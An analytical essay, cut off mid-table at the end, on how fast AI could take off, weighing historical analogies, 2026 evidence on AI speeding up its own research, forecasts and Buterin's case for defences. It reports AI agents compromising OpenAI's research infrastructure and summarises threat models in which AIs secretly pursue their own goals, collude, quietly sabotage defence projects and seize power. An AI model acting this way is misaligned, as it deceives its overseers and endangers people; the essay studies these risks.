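Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern example of a sudden jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives rose from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an advance equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several possible reasons, including the discovery of a new source of energy, the enormous cost of the Manhattan Project and the minimum amount of material needed to start a chain reaction.

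However, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United States never gained lasting control over other countries from its four-year monopoly. A sudden gain in capability therefore doesn't guarantee dominance, as Sandberg also argued. At least at first, the bomb wasn't clearly a cheaper way to destroy things than ordinary explosives.

The comparison with the bomb is less reassuring if AI can improve itself, because a bomb doesn't help its owner design the next one. If an AI developer had a four-year lead and its systems doubled in ability every three months, they would be sixteen doublings ahead, or about 65,000 times as capable as its nearest rival's. Leads that long seem unlikely while several companies and countries are building similar systems, but that reassurance comes from how close the rivals are, not from the history of the bomb.

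### Meeting a technology ready-made

A technology that develops gradually for the people who make it can still be sudden for everyone else. American inventors patented their first steamboat in 1788, and shipbuilders spent decades improving the design. When American steam warships arrived in what is now Tokyo Bay in 1853, most of the Japanese people who saw them had never seen a steamship before.

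The warships changed Japanese politics long before most families were much better off. Japan had adopted steamships about as late as Latin American countries. After the Meiji restoration of the 1860s brought in a modernising government, it adopted the other inventions of the nineteenth century about as quickly as the rest of today's rich countries, by Comin and Hobijn's estimates. Its factories passed through the age of steam unusually quickly because electricity arrived soon afterwards. Yet average income rose only from 42% of the rich-country average in 1870 to 56% in 1920.

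Latecomers can sometimes adopt a technology faster because others have done the slow work. Many developing countries went straight to mobile phones without building large landline networks. Fink and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for factors such as income, these countries now have more 4G coverage than advanced ones.

Adoption lags are also limited as evidence about danger because they measure only use. Japan had no steam navy in 1853, so by this measure the technology hadn't arrived, but foreign steamships were already forcing its government to change policy. Similarly, thieves can use AI to steal savings from someone who has never used it. Slow adoption protects people from harms that depend on their own use of a technology, such as following bad medical advice from an AI, but it protects them much less from what other people do with it.

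Most people are in the position of the Japanese in 1853, because a handful of companies develop the leading AI systems and everyone else receives finished versions. But new AI versions arrive every few months, so people get practice at adapting but not much time to do it. If AI systems eventually do most of the work of designing their successors, even the developers will receive each new version more or less ready-made.

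### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution. They mean that it will affect society through the same stages as earlier technologies. In his keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, described four stages:

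- Researchers improve the methods, and models become more capable.
- Companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write software.
- Early users learn what the products are good for.
- Organisations, laws and jobs change to make full use of them.

He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software, where people adopted AI relatively early. In his example, if AI can write very large programs that work well, each team might have its own custom software, and there might be much less need for software companies. Buying a better model is not enough to make this change. He also argues that "drop-in replacement", the idea that an AI agent can simply take over a worker's job, repeats the factory owners' mistake of connecting an electric motor to the old shafts.

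Narayanan relies on the view that manufacturers took about 40 years to learn how to use electricity. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, manufacturers spent much of that time waiting for cheap power, and his timetable for AI may be too long. People had to redesign work around motors, which could only turn things, but a sufficiently capable AI agent could fit itself into an existing job, as a new employee does, and might then help redesign it.

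His most important qualification is that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI beginning to improve itself. People who expect a hard take-off predict such a discontinuity, so his view is closer to theirs than the word "normal" suggests. Evidence of slow adoption so far therefore can't settle the argument between them, since both sides expect it.

They still disagree about what would happen afterwards. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about diffusion, and the history of electricity and computers supports it fairly well. It is much less relevant to what a developer or government could do with a very capable AI that it kept to itself.

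### AI's record so far

AI has spread very quickly, with more than a billion people using it in late 2026, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. This total is a poor measure of how much people use AI, since it includes those who occasionally ask for a recipe as well as those who work with it all day.

Software developers have gone further than most in adapting to AI. Narayanan says that many of them at first asked AI to write whole programs from a loose description, but this proved a poor way to make software that other people depend on. They have since worked out more careful ways to direct AI agents. Even in a field where AI improved very quickly, people needed time to learn to use it, as factory engineers did with electric motors.

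Electrification gives some idea of what AI could do to jobs. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity created more factory jobs than it destroyed, though the new ones paid less on average. Employment grew in industries where most firms were small, but not where most were large. The researchers suggest that large firms used cheaper power to raise their profit margins instead of their output.

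Even if total employment doesn't fall, AI could affect people very unevenly. If companies respond to it by hiring fewer people, someone with a secure job may notice nothing for years. The change would be gradual for the average worker but sudden for a graduate who finds that the usual entry-level openings have disappeared.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI requires much less new equipment from its users than electricity did. A factory owner needed wiring, motors and eventually a new building to use electricity, while an office worker can start using a new AI model on the computer they already have. The internet and mobile networks also required little installation by users, which helps explain why they spread so much faster than electric vehicles. But AI does need a lot of equipment in data centres and power stations, so a shortage of chips or electricity could make it expensive and slow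 its spread.

AI can also help install itself, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. An AI agent can connect old databases, write instructions for staff and test a new way of processing orders. This could remove much of the delay that David and Wright describe, especially where the old equipment is software.

Other delays are harder to remove. An AI can propose a better way to run a department, but the manager who would lose staff and influence may reject it. Insurers want to know who pays when an AI makes a mistake, and a hospital may need years of results before it trusts a new system with patients. Fast progress can also cause delay, because a company that expects next year's model to be much better and cheaper may put off an expensive reorganisation based on this year's.

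New firms may do more than old ones to speed up the adoption of AI. In the 1920s, much of the benefit of electricity came from new factories whose owners had no old shafts to work around. A new accounting firm could likewise use AI for most of its work from its first day and take customers from established rivals, without having to persuade existing managers to reorganise. How quickly this happens will depend partly on how easily new firms can enter a market. A software company can start in a week, while a new bank or hospital needs a licence, whether or not it uses AI.

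## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

AI companies can adopt AI more easily than almost any other business because most of their work already happens on computers and they need no licence to reorganise a research team. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much their own models contribute to AI research, and an outside group examined Anthropic's internal records. AI is probably speeding up this research, but nobody knows exactly how much. It is much less certain that each gain will make the next one come sooner.

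### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, described how its research staff used coding agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

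Running time is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend all day on something useless. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them.

According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, agents working without help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

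These are large gains for seven months, but an agent needs to be far more reliable to run a project alone. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row and one failure ruins it, an agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks will finish about one project in 2,400. At 90% it will finish about a third, and at 99% about nine in ten. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, steady gains in reliability could rather suddenly make agents able to complete whole projects, as steady gains in range made aeroplanes able to cross the Atlantic.

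An agent that needs help can still save a lot of time. In the six months before September's report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a researcher spends 30 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent still saves most of a working day.

OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Someone who would accept that trade thinks 60% of the team with agents is worth at least as much as the whole team without them. That implies agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is only an opinion, but it is much more modest than some claims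 AI company staff make about their own productivity.

None of this measures how fast OpenAI's research is progressing. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired more computers. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

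### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, its AI model, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from the company's own models. People supervised the work, and Anthropic recorded no cases of AI completing any of it entirely alone.

Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. If we take the February figure as 1% and extend a straight line, Claude will lead all the work by about February 2028. If we fit an S-curve instead, Claude will lead 92% of it by February 2027. Even if Claude led all the work, people might still supervise it.

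METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, provided better evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, training data and computing use, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to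 2.8.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On these figures, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier rate. AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years, and other causes account for the remaining 0.2. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted.

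Outsiders can't properly check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

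Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low for the future if AI takes over more kinds of research.

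### Productivity and the pace of research

In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

In an early trial, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later trial, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original group and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true gains could be larger, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the trial and AI might have helped most with those. METR also found that developers' own estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable.

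Even a true twelvefold gain on some tasks would speed up a company as a whole by less than that. If AI makes 46% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process runs about 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly the effect that METR attributes to AI at Anthropic, so the polls and the index may conflict less than they seem to.

Code output is another indirect measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that the code is no longer than necessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. AI could easily write more code than a job requires, and Anthropic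 could be using it on work that has little effect on its next model.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for the speedup. The company has committed to protecting its models more strongly and monitoring its AI development more closely if it reaches the threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said this might happen very soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's findings showed it already had. METR's central estimate is close to the threshold, but its range extends well to either side, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached it.

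METR also examined Anthropic's August assessment of these risks in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Even a company with full access to its own data can find it hard to tell when its models have crossed such a threshold.

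### A new trend or a late catch-up

A different explanation is that Anthropic made a single advance that OpenAI had made earlier. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train "reasoning models" that work through problems in many steps. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed the acceleration to these models.

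nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we might expect some company to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each of the two seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later.

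This fits the public scores well but doesn't explain why METR, which saw the private data, attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Perhaps better training methods started the acceleration and AI assistance then kept it going, in which case both explanations are partly right.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well, while a jump alone did not. How much of the recent gain we should expect to see repeated depends on how much came from faster progress, which would continue, rather than from a one-time jump.

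Epoch's public index provides a little more evidence. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. This was above the trend, but one model isn't enough to show whether the trend has become steeper.

A doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress over the past year is compatible with very different futures. If the pace stays at twice the earlier rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at that earlier rate. If it continues to double every year, they will bring about twenty years' worth.

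OpenAI's account is another reason to be cautious about crediting AI with faster progress. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the company's models got better at predicting text much faster in 2026, but that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. METR's 80% applies to one company, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be at different stages or measuring different parts of the process.

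### How strong the loop is

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in September that the feedback loop was still far too weak to produce an explosion. Naam pointed out that OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks without help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. At about 15 minutes, their success rate was 80%. On METR's standard coding tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks that take people three hours. Extrapolating from the public capability index, Naam estimated that newer models should reach 80% on test tasks of 4 to 11 hours, which is 16 to 44 times as long as in OpenAI's actual work.

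Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different. The comparison also counts a task as a failure if an agent needed any help, so it is a good measure of how close AI is to working alone but a poor one of how much it speeds people up. Naam later added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length at 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than leading forecasts implied. OpenAI's agents got much better at longer tasks in the same period. The findings are compatible because an agent can learn to do many difficult tasks and still fail at a fair number of easy ones.

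Naam's main conclusion was that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of the nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in AI would lead on average to only 0.1 to 0.2 others, instead of at least 1. An improvement made by people would then produce about 1.1 to 1.25 improvements in total, counting itself.

METR's figures allow a rough check on this interpretation. Let *s* be the current pace of progress as a multiple of the earlier pace, and suppose that AI causes 80% of the increase. AI's share of all current progress is then

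*k* = 0.8(*s* − 1)/*s*

In a steady chain reaction, the share of improvements that earlier improvements cause equals the average number that each one causes. If that number is *k*, the loop would have to be 1/*k* times as strong to sustain itself.

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of current progress | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 38% | 2.6 times |
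| 3 times | 53% | 1.9 times |

On this reading, Naam's range holds only if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. METR's report also weakens another of Naam's arguments. Noahpinion, the economics blog that published the essay, summarises that argument as saying there was no sign that AI progress was accelerating. But even at the highest figure in the table, the loop still depends on people.

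A serious limit of the calculation is that it describes only research that people and AI do together. *k* will rise as AI takes over more of the work. Once AI does all the research, every improvement will come from AI, so *k* will be 1 whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Which of these happens will then depend on the returns to research and the shortage of complements, as in the simple model of the feedback loop.

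Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these two questions. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately. He considers three links in the loop:

- More capable AI does more research work. This link seems much stronger than he had believed.
- More research work leads to more effective research overall, unless there are too few computers for experiments. The doubling of pace rules out the most severe version of this bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later.
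- More effective research leads to more capable AI. This link also looks somewhat stronger, because some of the recent progress came from advances that turned out to be easier than expected.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report. Some new methods may work only in very large models, and researchers could not discover or use those methods without more computing power, however many AI assistants they had.

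According to Noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each further unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. Their economic model suggested that new ideas in AI were probably getting harder to find, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

The newer evidence doesn't overturn Garicano and Imas's result. Anthropic's progress sped up after it greatly increased its use of AI labour, and OpenAI's median researcher used about four times as much AI in October as in mid-August. Research can advance faster even as each advance takes more effort, as happened with computer chips. To test their conclusion, we would need to compare progress with the combined research effort of people and AI. METR had access to much of the relevant data, which isn't public.

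### Forecasts before and after the report

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research in 2027. By the end of 2025, progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's modelled date for superintelligence was then 2034.

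After METR's report, the forecasters returned to a 2027 forecast. thezvi reports that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year unless developers deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it in about 2030. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Paul Christiano's new forecast is more surprising, because he had long defended a gradual take-off. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Weaker systems are already accelerating research, as he expected, so his position still differs from Yudkowsky's view that AI will jump ahead without warning. But he had also expected such systems to transform the world before AGI arrived, and if a takeover could be less than a year away, there is little time left for that.

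The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and without breaks, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week.

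In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, 900 times as much thinking made software progress only eight times as fast. By the same relation, Patel's fiftyfold increase would make progress a little over three times as fast, not 50 times. Patel's comparison with mathematics also works best for small, well-defined research questions, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for a large training run.

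Other forecasters have moved less or still expect a longer transition. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The blogger thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility but puts the chance below 50%.

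The agreement among forecasters who revised their dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and Cotra's argument that AI could become superintelligent within a year also starts from it. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Even if the new dates are right, they don't imply a hard take-off, because progress could still be slow after AI has automated the research.

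### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

The 2026 data show fast progress, probably faster than before, but no general jump of the kind some Singularity writers described. Some individual abilities have arrived more suddenly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, connects them to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or fragment of a text. A lower score means better predictions.

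OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for the model behind the original ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, the average uncertainty about the next fragment of text fell from a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.5. An upgraded model that reached 0.76, or about 2.1 options, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. These small improvements in prediction came with very large practical gains.

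Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could start producing an avalanche of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. If he is right, AI research itself could be one of the abilities that arrive suddenly after years of steady improvement. Steadily rising scores give less warning of such abilities than they seem to when nobody knows at which score each will appear.

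People outside the companies may get even less warning. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR needed their scores to estimate the full acceleration. As thezvi notes, someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Companies can also slow the loop themselves. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened security. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power that Astra-class models used for this kind of work fell by 59% the following week. But researchers used more computing power for other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

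These figures are very weak evidence of how fast the rest of society will change. They come from firms whose staff know the technology unusually well, can spend thousands of dollars a day on it and can often test an idea within hours. A school can't run the same class a thousand times, and it may need years to learn whether a new way of teaching benefits its pupils.

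## Whether defences and other technologies keep pace with AI

Slow change in schools and hospitals would be less worrying if the technologies that protect people from hostile or misused AI improved as fast as AI itself. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that the best-known scenario of a sudden take-off omits this possibility.

### *AI 2027* and Buterin's objection

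*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. Its AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August. By December it is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. The forecasters thought the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

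The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, called "race", the AI has secretly acquired goals of its own. By the end of 2028 it manages factories that make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American AI and its Chinese rival persuade their governments to replace them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves the AIs' goals and has no competitor. Most diseases have cures by then, but in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

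In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's capabilities stay "in roughly the same place". Yet an infographic in the scenario shows cancer and even ageing cured by 2029. He argued that a civilisation able to cure them should also be much better at stopping epidemics, securing its computers and recognising manipulation.

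Jobs, weapons, factories and medicine all change a great deal during the sudden AI take-off in *AI 2027*, so the static-world objection is too strong if it means that the whole world stands still. But the scenario does assume that people's ability to defend themselves without relying on the leading AI hardly improves, and its ending depends on this narrower static-world assumption.

People might also have enough time to prepare. In the scenario, about two and a half years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the attack, and robots are plentiful for much of that time. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

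### Cleaner air and faster tests

His most detailed example is airborne disease. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If defences bring the average below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin suggests three defences that would work against many diseases:

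- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps clean the air, which cuts transmission to a quarter.
- Automatic tests tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can isolate. This cuts transmission to a third.
- Treatments that strengthen the immune system in the airways cut it by a factor of 1.5.

Together they reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. The individual figures are rough guesses, and he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total. He thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

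Measles is a hard test of Buterin's claim. *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017), a systematic review, gives the usual estimate as 12 to 18. An eighteenfold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1. At 1, the outbreak would stop growing but wouldn't die out, so the claim only just holds.

The review also found estimates outside the range of 12 to 18. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) used 172 surveys from 57 countries. Three-quarters of its estimates were below 12, but about 12% were above 18, and the highest was 147. Defences that are more than enough in one place could therefore be far too weak in another.

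The share of places that have the defences matters even more. If a tenth of all transmission happens in homes and buildings that none of the measures reach, an 18-fold reduction everywhere else still leaves 15% of the original transmission (0.9/18 + 0.1 = 0.15), so the overall reduction is less than sevenfold.

| Defences | Infections per case, starting from 12 | Infections per case, starting from 18 |
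|---|---|---|
| Tenfold reduction everywhere | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Eighteenfold reduction everywhere | 0.67 | 1 |
| Eighteenfold reduction, missing a tenth of transmission | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Even starting from 12, the measures would have to reach about 97% of transmission to bring the number below one. Vaccines could make up some of the difference. If half the population were already immune, every figure in the table would halve.

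Imperfect defences could still slow a threat considerably. If each case of a disease infects 12 people on average, one case leads to about 250,000 new cases in the fifth round. If each infects 1.8, it leads to about 19, which gives doctors a much better chance of containing the outbreak. Buterin adds that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. That is plausible if the AI has a lot to lose, but less reassuring if it expects people to shut it down anyway.

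### Who would build the defences

Critics of this argument worried more about who would design such defences than about whether they could work. Under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the commenter abramdemski pointed out that all the best AIs belong to one coalition at this stage of the scenario. People would be asking these AIs to design defences against the AIs themselves. If a particular defence would prevent a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version.

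Kokotajlo thought they could do this without arousing suspicion, by running many impressive defence projects and neglecting only the ones that would stop them. Tom Davidson, whose models of software progress appear earlier, suggested that the company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. But the check gets weaker as the AI becomes more capable than the experts, because they won't notice that an idea is missing if they have never thought of it. Davidson also doubted that a company would go to so much trouble.

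Buterin's argument therefore depends on there being several independent AIs, as he recognises. He says defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. For defence to work, he adds, local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must also be unable to disable everyone's computer defences at once, or to control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

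Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose to it. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed tolerable, because both a takeover and the defences against it would need physical equipment that takes years to install.

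They are partly talking about different kinds of work, and a short delay is much more serious in computer security than in construction. At the height of the take-off in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. If that speed lasted, a six-month lead would equal about 26 years of research at the old pace, and a rival that far behind might not recognise the leader's plan. But if putting filters in a country's buildings takes three years, starting six months late means finishing in three and a half.

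In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that accelerating growth widens a lead, as it does in the models of the feedback loop. In the worst case, a sudden discovery such as nanotechnology would let its owner find all the other improvements first. He doubted that competitors would stay close in such unpredictable conditions. So his hope for balanced defences depends partly on AI not improving too suddenly.

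More companies may not mean many more independent AIs. As abramdemski noted, companies use similar methods and data, so their systems could share the same faults. Suppose each of five AIs has a 60% chance of being untrustworthy. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five are untrustworthy is about 8%. If the faults all have the same cause, it is still 60%. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added that several hostile AIs might cooperate against people and divide what they gained. *AI 2027* depicts the American and Chinese AIs doing this.

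### Whether people could keep up

Better defences might also come from more capable people. In *The Nöoscene*, Cascio (2009) argued that the advances needed to build a machine mind would also improve the tools people think with, so "we could always be a step ahead". He expected most of the improvement to come from software outside the body, such as filters that learn what deserves our attention and assistants that help us plan. Drugs might also improve memory. He wasn't relying on brain implants, which he thought would soon become obsolete, like any other gadget.

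The Foresight Institute similarly argued that people would put each new piece of AI to use as soon as it appeared, so human-level intelligence would be "a moving target". It thought machines would almost certainly overtake individuals without such tools but couldn't overtake civilisation, because they would be part of it. This last claim is partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't rule out a civilisation becoming far more capable while its people lose control of what it does.

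In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that enhanced people could keep up with AI. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could never have competed with the Model T car. They accept that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but argue that engineers would build the racing car long before the horse.

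They also doubt that connecting brains to computers would help enough. Screens already deliver information to the brain efficiently, and nobody knows how to load a skill or an experience into it directly. If neuroscientists began to learn how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery first. In that case, progress on enhancing people would speed up AI too.

Better tools may not keep people ahead of AI, because the work people still do themselves limits how fast the whole job can go, as it does in AI research. Suppose AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job and a person spends one hour on the decisions. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the team's time falls from ten hours to about an hour and five minutes, nearly all of it spent on the person's decisions. An AI of the same speed that can make those decisions equally well finishes alone in six minutes.

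Cascio's argument is therefore strongest while people contribute something AI can't. Once they no longer do, enhancement would have to speed up human thought itself, and nothing in his forecast would speed it up enough. Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to enhance themselves, because cleverer people might find a way out of the danger even if they could never match a superintelligence.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

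Computer security tests whether defenders can use AI as quickly as attackers. Buterin is more optimistic about it than most specialists. He expects that if everyone has very good AI for finding bugs, developers will find the flaws in their software before they release it. He accepts that attackers would have an advantage for a while if they were the only ones with such a tool.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave about 50 partners access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was to secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company said the bottleneck in security had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

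Some organisations kept up well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older AI model in the browser two versions earlier, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities in a month*. Open-source projects, which publish code for anyone to use and often have few maintainers, did much worse. By late May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

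Later counts show different trends. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave figures for the middle of the year. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) based its September count on Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, and updated that count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic (2026) publishes its own totals.

| Date and type of count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known fixes | Share fixed |
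|---|---|---|---|
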